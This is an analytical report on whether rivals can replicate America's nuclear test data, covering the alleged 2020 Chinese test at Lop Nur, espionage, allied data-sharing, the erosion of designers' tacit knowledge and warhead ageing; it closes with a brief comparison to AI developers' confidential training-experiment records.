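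Tests of several hundred tons threaten the American lead more than smaller tests do because they can show boosting begin. The 1995 JASON group that discussed a 500-ton limit, chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, thought that tests too small to start boosting were of limited value to the United States. Tests of 500 tons could add to long-term confidence in American warheads, but only if the country kept conducting them, which would turn a comprehensive ban into a limit on yields. The group gave such tests a lower priority than stockpile stewardship and larger performance margins.

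Drell's group was considering a country that had already tested its warheads at full scale. A rival could likewise use 500-ton tests to check that a familiar or altered primary still started properly. Proving a new two-stage warhead with them would be harder, because they would provide no data on how the secondary performed. Both JASON's assessment and the National Research Council's table suggest that small tests are much more useful as a supplement to full-scale data than as a replacement for it.

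A country that wanted to learn a lot from secret tests would probably need a series of them, and each would add to the risk of discovery. The National Research Council's committee gives the example of a country with a 90 per cent chance of hiding any one test. Its chance of hiding two is 81 per cent, and of hiding three, 73 per cent. By the same calculation, its chance of hiding ten, about as many as a new American warhead typically took, is 35 per cent. A single test could still be worth the risk for a country with one specific question about a warhead.

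### The event of 22 June 2020

The American accusation against China is the most detailed public claim of a secret test since the moratoria began. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, made it in a speech on 6 February 2026, which the United States circulated as the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The only test he dated was one on 22 June 2020.

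Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT. The State Department had expressed concerns since 2019. But the Hoover Institution points out that the department's April 2025 compliance report identified no new problems with testing moratoria. The alleged test was by then almost five years old. The American government may have received new intelligence, reanalysed old data, or changed its mind about what to make public.

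On 17 February, Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from the Lop Nur test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Six days later he told the Geneva conference that the signals indicated a single explosion and were not typical of mining, the Star Tribune (2026) reported. Mines usually set off a rapid sequence of smaller blasts.

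The Kazakh station belongs to the CTBTO's monitoring network, but the CTBTO did not endorse the American conclusion. The CTBTO (2026) said on 17 February that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 universal time on the day in question. The network can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more. These two were far below that level, and the CTBTO could not confidently assess their cause from its data alone.

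Eleven days earlier, it had said that the network detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, cited that first statement when he rejected the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The statement was weaker evidence than he suggested, because the network cannot identify the cause of such a weak signal and therefore cannot rule out a small test.

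China has denied the accusation several times. On 11 February a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of inventing a pretext for its own tests. Mao Ning, another ministry spokesperson, repeated the denial two weeks later (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026). However, according to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), China did not comment on the seismic events themselves. Yeaw said that China had also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site.

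### What independent analysts found

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the same time. Liang reports that its compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. But an earthquake can look the same, especially when only one station has a good recording. NORSAR said on 19 February that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

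Later studies have not settled the matter. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found no signature of a seismic event at the test site. The United States Geological Survey did record a magnitude 4.1 event that day, but it occurred about 200 kilometres away, at a depth of 10 kilometres, more than an hour after the alleged test.

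The seismologist Ivan Kitov searched the monitoring data for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method, comparing the recordings with signals from 76 earlier events in the region. The method works because events close together produce similar waves. Kitov (2026), *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reports 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most happened during the day in places with a history of activity, so Kitov thought they came mainly from mining and other industrial work. Only one of the 30 appeared in the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin. It was almost certainly the larger event that the Geological Survey had recorded, and Kitov considered it too strong to be the alleged test.

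Kitov did not identify a nuclear test, but his study is only weak evidence that none took place. He took the date from news reports and did not examine the two signals at 9:18 individually. His method also works best near the sites of earlier recorded events, and no analyst had yet reviewed his automatic results.

Rombach finds the American case more persuasive. He thinks the second signal could have come from an underground chamber collapsing after the explosion. The CTBTO's coordinates fit this explanation poorly because they place the two events about 60 kilometres apart. But location estimates for such weak signals can be badly wrong, and NORSAR could not determine the position precisely either. Rombach accepts that the evidence is inconclusive and that an accident could explain the event.

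The United States may have other evidence. Weitz suggests in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* that it could include images, intercepted communications, traces of radioactive material or human sources. Publishing it might expose how the government got it. Outsiders therefore have reason to take the accusation seriously, but they can't check it. The CTBTO cannot yet inspect the site, and an inspection becomes less useful as time passes.

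### How large the explosion might have been

If the event was a nuclear explosion, its yield is very uncertain. For regions where seismic waves travel well, the National Research Council relates the magnitude *m* of a small underground explosion to its yield *Y*, in kilotons, by *m* = 4.45 + log₁₀*Y*. A magnitude of 2.75 then gives a yield of about 0.02 kilotons, or 20 tons. For other regions the council uses 4.05 instead of 4.45, and the same magnitude gives 50 tons.

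| Basis for the estimate | Yield in tons |
|---|---|
| Figure given by Weitz | 5 |
| Yeaw's estimate for an ordinary underground test | 10 |
| National Research Council formula, good wave travel | 20 |
| National Research Council formula, poorer wave travel | 50 |
| Rombach's estimate for a muffled explosion | 200 to 400 |

The highest yield estimate is 80 times the lowest. Most of the difference comes from the American claim that China muffled the explosion, which would make its yield hard to judge from the seismic signal. The United States imitated a muffled test with conventional explosives in September 2026, according to Trevithick (2026), *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. Data from that experiment may eventually help narrow such estimates, though the United States would still have to know what China did at Lop Nur.

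The yield affects what China could have learned. An explosion of 5 to 50 tons could have been a safety test or part of work on low-yield weapons. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Michigan Public (2026) that there were "benign" and "less benign" explanations for the larger tests China was allegedly planning. The benign one is that China wants to make sure its weapons won't explode by accident. Chinese scientists admitted in 1990 that an accident could cause some of their warheads to produce a nuclear yield, so they had a reason to study this.

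Rombach suspects the test was for work on simulations and battlefield warheads, partly because he thinks 200 to 400 tons would be unusually high for a safety test. The National Research Council's table partly supports him, since it shows that an experienced country could use tests of this size for both purposes. But his argument depends on the yield calculated for a muffled explosion, and at Yeaw's figure of ten tons a safety test remains plausible. The council's committee noted that safety tests could produce more energy than planned, in the range of 1 to 100 tons.

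One explosion at any of these yields would not give China anything like the American test archive. It could answer a specific question or provide one more result to compare with simulations. A long series at hundreds of tons would be more serious, because China has modern computers and some good measurements from its last full-scale tests to combine with the new data. DiNanno implied in his speech that there had been several tests, but the United States has not published enough to show whether China has conducted such a series.

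### What espionage gave the Soviet Union and China

The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied an American design that Klaus Fuchs and other spies had described. The historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet scientists had ideas for a lighter and more powerful bomb, but built the American one first because they knew it had worked, and in this sense they had stolen the most important result of the first American test. They still tested their copy, since spies could not tell them whether Soviet factories had made the parts correctly.

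The best-known later accusation came from a U.S. House committee chaired by Christopher Cox. The Cox Report, declassified in May 1999, said that China had stolen classified information on seven American thermonuclear warheads, including every type then deployed on American ballistic missiles. The committee concluded that the thefts had helped China move in a few years from 1950s technology to modern designs that had taken the United States decades and many tests to develop. It also warned that stolen simulation codes and data, used on powerful computers, could reduce China's need for further tests.

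Some of the committee's evidence came from a Chinese document, dated 1988, that contained classified details of the W88 submarine warhead. An informant gave it to the Central Intelligence Agency in 1995. The agency later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, so China presumably wanted the United States to see the document, for unclear reasons. The document shows that China knew certain facts about the W88, but it doesn't show how much those facts helped Chinese designers.

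American intelligence agencies were more cautious in an April 1999 damage assessment, which an outside panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed. They agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern American warheads. This had probably accelerated its work on future weapons by helping its scientists concentrate on promising approaches and avoid some dead ends. The agencies did not know whether China had obtained blueprints, but they thought it more likely that China had used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. They also couldn't determine how much espionage had contributed compared with open publications, contacts with foreign scientists and China's own work.

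The agencies' account fits the history of China's neutron bomb better than the idea that theft can replace testing. According to the Cox Report, China stole information on an American neutron warhead from Livermore in the late 1970s. If the theft happened as the report describes, China still needed six tests, four of them failures, to turn the stolen information into a working weapon.

The evidence about smaller missile warheads is less clear. China tested a much more modern primary in September 1992, four years after the date on the W88 document, which is consistent with the use of stolen information. But Chinese scientists had been working on smaller warheads since well before 1988. Without knowing exactly what China stole and when, outsiders can't tell how many tests it saved. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had long advised the American government, argued in a Stanford University critique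 in December 1999 that the Cox committee had claimed far more than its evidence supported.

### The files that Wen Ho Lee copied

Besides warhead designs, a rival could try to steal the codes and data that let American scientists predict how a warhead will perform. The fear that China had obtained this material was central to the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who worked on weapon simulations.

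In the 1990s Lee copied many files from the laboratory's classified computers to a less secure system and to portable tapes. The files included simulation codes, data on material properties and input files describing particular weapons. Investigators had first suspected him of giving China information about the W88, but prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets to any country. In December 1999 they charged him with 59 counts of mishandling information. After nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him. Lee said he had destroyed the missing tapes, and no public evidence shows that another government received them.

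Weapon scientists disagreed about how useful the files would be to a foreign government. Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos, testified that they could "change the global strategic balance" if they reached the wrong hands along with someone who knew how to use them. Paul Robinson, then director of Sandia, also considered the danger extremely serious. John Richter, a retired Los Alamos designer, testified that nearly all the information was already in open publications and that its loss would do little harm.

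Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who later criticised untested warheads, argued in a May 1999 letter to the *Wall Street Journal* that no country would stockpile a weapon on the basis of another country's computer codes. He had a good point, because a government that stole a code would not know all its faults, or whether someone had altered it.

The disagreement was partly about the equations, which a competent physicist can often find in a textbook, and partly about the adjustments that made the codes work. Designers had calibrated the codes to individual American tests, so a code with its settings and input files contained some of those tests' results, even without the original measurements. Richter could therefore be right that most of the physics was public, and Younger that the complete collection was valuable.

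The settings would be hard to use properly without the records that explain them. Suppose a stolen code includes a correction that made it match five tests of one kind of primary. A foreign designer could apply the same correction to a different primary and get a precise but wrong answer. An American designer could look up the five tests, investigate why the correction was needed, and decide whether the new primary was similar enough for it to apply.

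Unlike a country that has never tested, China could check a stolen code by running it on its own tested devices and comparing the predictions with the results. If the code did well on most of the 45 tests, Chinese scientists would have some reason to trust it for similar warheads. Agnew's objection is therefore weaker for China than for a new nuclear state. But China could not run this check for designs that only the United States had tested, and American data would be most useful for those designs.

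### Britain and the 1958 agreement

Allied sharing is the clearest evidence that one country can use another's test data, because both sides try to make the transfer work. Britain is the main example. Under the agreement of July 1958, American and British scientists began exchanging detailed information about warheads, and Britain soon adopted American designs. American law allowed such exchanges only with an ally that had made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. Britain's hydrogen bomb tests of 1957 and 1958 helped it meet this condition.

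Britain conducted 21 tests on its own between 1952 and 1958, then 24 with the United States in Nevada over nearly 30 years. American help saved Britain a great deal of testing, as its low number of tests per warhead type suggests, but did not eliminate the need. British scientists still wanted to test their own versions and changes, even when they could consult the Americans.

The agreement also gave Britain access to American scientists, which a thief would find hard to get. The two countries' scientists have met in joint working groups for decades, so a British designer who doesn't understand an old result can ask someone who does. In 2024 the two governments amended the agreement so that its provisions no longer needed periodic renewal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States from giving Britain complete warheads, but it does not prevent this exchange of information between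 two recognised nuclear powers.

### American help for France

France received help later and more indirectly. In *The Covert French Connection*, a 1989 *Foreign Policy* article, the political scientist Richard Ullman reported that American officials had secretly assisted the French programme since the early 1970s. To avoid handing over restricted information, they used what participants called "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their plans and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track.

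Even yes-or-no answers from an ally can save tests. Suppose designers have eight possible approaches, only one of which will work. Testing them one at a time may take seven tests. If an ally will tell them whether the right approach is in a particular group, they can halve the list with each answer and find it in three questions. They will still have to build the weapon and probably test it, but they can skip most of the failures. The 1999 damage assessment described a similar benefit to China from espionage.

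In June 1996, a few months after France's last test, the United States and France signed an agreement to cooperate on maintaining their weapons without testing. Press reports said it would let them exchange data for computer simulation. They were already cooperating on the large lasers that both countries planned to build. The details of what each side provides are classified, so outsiders can't say how much American data French scientists use to certify their current warheads. Data from France's own 210 tests, including the final series it designed for this purpose, may be enough for most of those warheads.

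Sharing data with allies can also strengthen the American position. The United States, Britain and France have conducted 1,285 tests, counting joint tests once. American scientists presumably learn something from British and French results, although the three countries don't combine all their data.

### If Russia shared its data with China

America's rivals could share data too. China is widely believed to have given Pakistan a bomb design that China had tested in the 1960s. In early 2004 Libya handed over documents that American officials identified as describing this design. Libya had obtained them from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. It had no means of building the weapon, but the National Research Council's committee noted that a country could develop a more advanced weapon without testing if another country gave it a design that had already been tested.

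A transfer of test data from Russia to China would affect the American lead more than any other. Together the two countries have conducted 760 tests, about 17 times China's own total. DiNanno said in his February speech that Russia was helping China produce weapons-grade nuclear material. He did not claim that Russia was sharing test data, and there is no good public evidence that it has. Russia may not want to strengthen a powerful neighbour, but sharing its data could do more to close China's gap than many years of very small tests.

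China would face some of the same difficulties with Russian data as with stolen American data. Its scientists would need to know how the instruments worked and which results the Russians no longer trusted. If Russia sent experienced designers along with the records, as the United States in effect did for Britain, China could overcome many of these difficulties. It would then have evidence about a wide range of full-scale explosions that it had not conducted itself.

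### What the three routes can replace

None of the three routes gives a rival the American archive, unless someone steals or shares it on a scale that the public record does not show. But a rival that wants only a particular weapon doesn't need the whole archive. A few small tests might be enough for a low-yield battlefield warhead. For a modern missile warhead, a tested design from an ally would be much more useful, because small tests cannot reproduce the full explosion.

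Theft can save a country from testing ideas that another has already rejected, and stolen codes can condense the results of many tests. Theft is least useful when designers depart from the stolen design, since they may not know which details they can safely change. Sharing is more useful in that case because they can ask the original designers. Britain continued testing even after it gained access to American results, so close cooperation did not replace all the evidence its scientists wanted from their own devices.

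"Unreplicable" is therefore too strong a description of the American advantage. Very small tests alone would not give China data to match that from hundreds of full-scale explosions, but Russia could transfer a large amount of data to China. Russia itself has much less to replicate. The American lead over China depends partly on secrecy and on Moscow's choices, neither of which a test ban can guarantee.

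## Whether the value of old test data lasts

Even test data that no rival can copy would lose their value if American scientists forgot how to use them. Most of the people who ran the tests have retired. Someone who joined a weapons laboratory at 25 in 1992, the year of the last American test, turned 59 in 2026. The warheads have also aged and changed.

### Knowledge that people cannot write down

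Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued in a 1995 article that a long halt to design and testing could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. MacKenzie published a later version of the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

One argument that old test data may lose some of its value rests on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words, symbols or computer files, so it survives as long as someone keeps a copy. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by doing and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. It is passed on through practice and fades when nobody practises. If weapon design depends on tacit knowledge, and nobody designs or tests a weapon for perhaps two generations, later scientists will have to reinvent part of that knowledge even if they have every document.

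A rival that stole the whole American archive would still lack the knowledge that American designers never wrote down, which helps protect the American lead. But the United States could also lose that knowledge when its designers retire, which weakens the lock-in argument.

The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a prediction within 25 per cent of the actual yield was "pretty good". Because simulations were incomplete, experienced designers used their judgement to decide which parts of them to trust. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee had tried to write a classified textbook of weapon design but couldn't.

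Manufacturing also required judgement. In the late 1980s, production plants asked Livermore 150 to 200 times a month, for each type of weapon, whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. For one cruise missile warhead, engineers found no instrument as good as the human eye for telling when a metal surface was clean enough to bond.

Many of the interviewees opposed a test ban, so they had a motive to exaggerate the importance of judgement that only testing can teach. But according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement was important. Neither did the computer specialists, who had some reason to defend their simulations.

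### What later bomb programmes showed

If written knowledge were enough, countries that started later should have built their first bombs faster. MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates show the opposite.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Help with design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier programme |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen description of the American bomb |
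| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Some Soviet data |

Britain had the best start. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, and they compiled a manual from memory. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. Nobody could stop the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly either, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1944 British planners expected their whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

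These comparisons are rough. Each country also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which took time unrelated to weapon design, and some governments were in more of a hurry than others. Livermore avoided this delay because it could use existing American material. When it opened in 1952, its staff also had access to the records at Los Alamos, but the two laboratories were on bad terms and did not easily work together in person. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, both fizzled, the first leaving its tower standing, and no Livermore test succeeded until March 1955. But Livermore had chosen an unfamiliar core material instead of copying Los Alamos, so its failures may have resulted more from its ambition than from missing skills.

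Other evidence counts against the argument. Every foreign programme in the table apparently succeeded in its first test. Four countries followed the United States from fission bombs to hydrogen bombs, and three of them took less time than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept both points and add that future designers would know a bomb was possible and could learn some of the relevant skills from work on nuclear power or conventional explosives.

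The history shows fairly convincingly that documents alone do not preserve all the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons, but it gives little evidence of how fast unwritten knowledge is lost. It also mostly concerns simple first bombs, which can work despite mistakes. Modern American warheads have boosted primaries that designers pushed close to what some of them called "the cliff", the point where a small change might stop the primary from igniting the secondary. These warheads depend most on experienced judgement, so the most advanced American knowledge may also be the easiest to lose.

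Some scholars see the erosion of tacit knowledge as an opportunity. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists it among the factors that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

### Three generations of designers

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who began studying Livermore in 1987, described three generations of weapon scientists in a 2005 essay. The first invented the atomic and hydrogen bombs. The second refined them through hundreds of tests, with each improvement smaller than the last. The third has trained since 1992 on simulations and smaller experiments.

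In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Gusterson writes that Livermore used nuclear tests to train young designers and decide whose judgement to trust, as well as to check weapons. He accepts that the laboratory has since found new ways to train and assess designers, but doubts that outsiders can tell how well these methods work. In 1995 a senior designer likened an inexperienced colleague using a simulation to a drunk driver, wrongly sure that his judgement was good.

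Gusterson also noticed that within about a decade Livermore had gone from insisting tests were essential to saying they were not. New evidence may have changed its scientists' minds, but the large budget for stockpile stewardship may have done so too. Writing around 2015, he cited the failure of Livermore's laser to reach ignition as a reason to distrust simulations. The laser reached ignition in 2022, which weakens that example, although the early predictions were still wrong.

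Some habits of caution from the testing era have survived, and scientists who have never seen a nuclear test can learn them from those who have. Joyce Guzik came to Los Alamos as a doctoral student in 1987 and learned partly from Merri Wood-Schultz, the lead designer for six nuclear tests. *Bridging Divider* (Grant, 2021) describes how Guzik watched her mentor oversee the assembly of a device and saw that a designer should not stand by passively. Wood-Schultz also told younger colleagues about questions she had thought were stupid until they led an engineer to notice a mistake. Guzik later asked such questions in her own work and now has similar stories to pass on.

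### The people who remain

No good public count exists of how many people with test experience still work at the laboratories. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees thought the country had about 80 good designers at its peak, around 1976, and about 50 in the late 1980s. Another put the later figure at about 70. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work, about a third of weapons designers left between 1989 and 1994. Grant wrote in February 2021 that very few people who had worked directly on tests remained at Los Alamos, and there are almost certainly fewer now.

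The laboratories still have designers, but they increasingly lack people who have predicted the result of a nuclear test and been wrong. IGCC's *John Scott of Los Alamos National Laboratory Weighs In*, an interview with the head of the Los Alamos design division, puts the division's size at 220 people. The interviewee who counted 70 designers in the late 1980s placed only about 30 of them at Los Alamos, but he was probably using a much narrower definition of "designer".

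The United States has also lost people who knew how to run a nuclear test. Partly for this reason, Frankel and colleagues doubt that the country could meet its own deadlines for resuming tests. New crews would have to relearn how to shield instruments and keep radioactive gas underground, and the old crews documented some of these skills badly. In 1970, gas from the Baneberry test escaped through an undetected crack in the rock, but Los Alamos then went more than twenty years without a leak.

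Losing these skills would mainly make new data slower and riskier to collect. It would affect old data less, though a scientist who doesn't know how a particular detector behaved may misread its results.

A shortage of design work may do more harm. Miller opposes renewed testing but says that the skills needed to make major changes to a warhead have atrophied. Scheber (2025) similarly says that extending the lives of old warheads exercises only a few critical skills at a time, and recommends prototypes and more experiments so that inexperienced designers can develop judgement. The W87-1 and W93 programmes now give designers some of this practice without a nuclear test.

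### Fogbank

The best-known case of lost knowledge involves Fogbank, a classified material the United States used in the W76 submarine warhead. In the 2000s the NNSA needed more of it to refurbish the W76. GAO reported in March 2009 that the government had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. These problems delayed the refurbishment by about a year and cost roughly $69 million.

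The agency considered replacing Fogbank with a different material, but according to GAO, simulations at Los Alamos were not good enough to show conclusively that the substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank. The old test data came from warheads that contained Fogbank, and scientists could not confidently apply the results to a warhead without it.

A Los Alamos article later in 2009 explained what had gone wrong. The raw material used in the 1980s had contained an impurity that modern cleaning removed. The original workers had not known that Fogbank needed the impurity.

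Fogbank therefore only partly supports MacKenzie and Spinardi. Records were poor and experienced workers had left, which fits their argument. But the old workers had never known the most important fact and had succeeded partly by luck, so the missing knowledge was not a skill they had failed to pass on. Their successors eventually made the material, understood it better, and could write down what they had learned.

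### Ageing plutonium and replaced parts

Even perfect test records describe warheads only as they were when they exploded. American tests mostly used fairly new plutonium, and the plutonium in today's warheads has been decaying for decades. When a plutonium atom decays, it becomes uranium and throws out a helium nucleus, and the recoil knocks thousands of neighbouring atoms out of place. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in a weapon, has a half-life of 24,100 years, so only about 0.3 per cent of it decays in a century. But the damage and trapped helium could change the metal's density or strength.

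Estimates of how long a pit will last have mostly risen.

| Date | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2006 | Earlier official estimate | 45 to 60 years |
| 2006 | Los Alamos and Livermore | At least 85 to 100 years for most pits |
| 2006 | JASON's review of their work | More than 100 years for most primaries |
| 2012 | Livermore | No unexpected ageing in samples equivalent to 150 years old |
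| 2019 | JASON | No new lifetime, and a call for more research |

The laboratories could not wait a century for results, so they mixed in plutonium-238, whose 88-year half-life means it damages the metal much faster. The method is sensible but imperfect, because the metal has less time to repair itself when damage builds up quickly. In 2019 JASON said that research on ageing had not received enough priority and urged the government to resume making pits as soon as possible.

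Most American pits date from about 1978 to 1989, so they were roughly 37 to 48 years old in 2026. The oldest have passed the lower end of the earlier estimate but are well within the later ones. Plutonium aging is therefore unlikely to make the old test data irrelevant soon, although no nuclear test has confirmed this.

Replaced parts may be a bigger difficulty. A warhead has thousands of parts, and engineers cannot always obtain the same ones again. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources pointed out that supposed improvements can also fail in new ways. Suppose engineers make 20 independent changes to a warhead, each with a 99 per cent chance of being harmless. The chance that all 20 are harmless is 82 per cent. Engineers examine each change and can reduce these risks, but changes that each look minor can still add up to a warhead very different from the tested version. Guzik expects the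 stockpile eventually to consist of updated systems that nobody has fully tested.

Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer who supported a test ban, wanted the United States to keep its stockpile close to the test data by replacing old warheads with identical copies. Gusterson, a scholar at the Institute for Advanced Study, says Russia's approach was closer to Kidder's, while American laboratories let warheads change as they refurbished them. The Fogbank episode shows, however, that engineers may not know what they have to copy.

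### Defects after the 1958 halt

The United States has stopped testing before, with discouraging results. In 1987 Miller and two Livermore colleagues reported to Congress that a third of the weapon types fielded after 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems. Mark Schneider cited their study at the December 2025 symposium that Trachtenberg moderated. Schneider added that four designs in the 1961 stockpile had problems that only further tests could resolve, and that many of the W47 warheads on Polaris submarines would have been duds.

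Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees remembered that halt and said people grew to trust their simulations more as it went on, especially after some senior colleagues left. Then an underground test showed that scientists had severely underestimated the effect of tritium decay on a warhead. The result threw doubt on many other weapons.

That halt lasted less than three years, and the present one has lasted more than ten times as long. But the weapons were at very different stages of development during the two halts. Kidder replied in 1987 that most of the troubled warheads had entered service without enough development or testing. Miller now says that many of the problems in his own study came early in the development of the modern stockpile and are extremely unlikely to recur. Fetter found that designers resolved most defects within four years of first production, which supports both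 Kidder and Miller.

The W47's most notorious fault was also mechanical. Published histories describe a safety wire inside the core that became brittle in storage, so that it could break or jam as a motor pulled it out. Engineers can find such a fault by taking a warhead apart.

The earlier halt is therefore good evidence of what can go wrong when a country fields new designs without proper testing, but weaker evidence about old warheads that scientists have studied for decades. The tritium problem is a partial exception because it concerned ageing. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they now understood that effect well, but also that the weapons of the time had been more forgiving than modern ones. The history will become more relevant if the United States fields warheads that differ substantially from those it has tested.

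### Annual certification and training

The main evidence that knowledge has survived is the annual assessment, which the government created when it chose a zero-yield ban in the 1990s. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of Strategic Command tell the president, through the secretaries of energy and defence, whether any warhead needs a nuclear test. Design teams present their findings to the directors, while teams from the rival laboratory and internal red teams analyse the same data independently. The commander consults a separate panel. The directors and the commander have never concluded that a test was necessary. According to Miller, the risks they found were minimal, and a test would not have reduced them much.

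Thirty years of favourable assessments are weaker evidence than thirty independent checks would be, because the same institutions produced them, largely from the same data and with similar methods. If designers' judgement had slowly worsened without their noticing, they would probably have kept certifying the weapons. One insider raised this danger in 1993, when 22 current and retired members of Los Alamos met to discuss its future, warning that there would be "no shortage of people" willing to certify untested weapons.

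Exercises that a scientist can fail provide better evidence. New designers at Los Alamos simulate old tests and compare their answers with the measurements. Gibson describes a course there, often called a graduate programme in nuclear weapons, that trains scientists this way. Mary Hockaday, the retired physicist who worked on test instruments, calls the comparison "still the final exam". Trainees who have not seen the results are making a real prediction, even though their teachers know the answer. The exercise cannot give them the experience of designing something new and watching it fail, but laser and subcritical experiments can, on a smaller scale.

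The laboratories have preserved some experience in other ways. The Los Alamos archive includes oral histories, and in 2021 Wendee Brunish, a specialist in containing underground explosions, was still teaching people from the intelligence agencies about test operations. Los Alamos scientists still use procedures from the testing era, such as dry runs before an experiment. Hockaday moved from nuclear tests to subcritical experiments.

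Better physics can also make some tacit knowledge unnecessary. In the 1980s, designers needed long experience to choose the right adjustments for processes that their simulations left out. A modern simulation that calculates those processes correctly does not need the adjustments. Livermore's solution of the energy balance problem is probably an example, since designers no longer have to work around a discrepancy that their predecessors could not explain. With enough progress of this kind, a country can lose experienced people and still learn more from its old tests than they could.

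### Do rivals forget too?

The United States could lose much of its knowledge and still keep its lead if its rivals lost theirs at the same rate. Suppose American knowledge starts at 100 units and a rival's at 40. If both lose 2 per cent a year, the United States will always have two and a half times as much. If the United States loses 2 per cent a year and the rival only 1 per cent, the rival catches up after about 90 years. If the United States loses 4 per cent a year and the rival 1 per cent, the rival catches up after about 30 years, less than the time since the last American test. Nobody can measure the real rates, but a large lead would last for a long time unless the United States lost knowledge much faster than its rivals.

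Russia, the United States and China have gone without nuclear tests for similar lengths of time. By late 2026, 36 years had passed since the last Soviet test, 34 since the last American one and 30 since the last Chinese one. Because China stopped slightly later, a few more of its test veterans may still be working, but this advantage is small and temporary.

In the 1990s Russian laboratories sometimes went months without paying wages, so they probably lost staff and interrupted the training of replacements. American laboratories had steadier funding. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, stockpile stewardship started with $4.5 billion a year and had grown to over $8 billion by about 2015. The program gave new American designers something to work on and much better tools for learning from old tests.

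The United States may have kept its lead in understanding warheads while falling behind in the skills needed to make them. It closed its main pit factory in 1989 and is still trying to restore large-scale production. China has added hundreds of warheads to its arsenal since 2019, so its factory workers have had plenty of recent practice. Russia's policy of replacing old warheads with copies would also have kept its production workers busy, though it may have given designers little to do.

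Secret tests could widen the difference. If Russia and China have conducted very small nuclear explosions, as American officials say, their crews have kept practising how to contain and measure an explosion. Even if the tests taught designers little about warheads, that experience would help either country collect better data if full-scale testing resumed.

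## Comparisons with the experimental records and evaluations of AI developers

American nuclear test data have kept much of their value because no country can openly produce more without ending its moratorium. AI developers also run expensive experiments and hide many of the results from competitors, but a rival with enough chips and skilled researchers can run similar experiments, and no test ban prevents this. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably Ukraine's battlefield data, because a country at peace can't collect its own.

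Many people compare AI with nuclear weapons. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Gibbons writes about command, safety and the Manhattan Project, and others draw lessons from arms control. The judgements below about how closely each AI asset resembles test data are this report's inferences, and the sources are cited only for particular facts.

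### Records of training experiments

AI developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips to adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. Researchers usually test ideas on small models before starting a large training run. They record what they changed, how well each model performed and which ideas failed. Later researchers can use these records to check predictions and avoid repeating mistakes, much as weapon designers use data from old nuclear tests.

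Developers evidently think some of this information would help competitors. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed the performance of released and unreleased models, the computing used to train them, staffing data and employee surveys. METR published its conclusions in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

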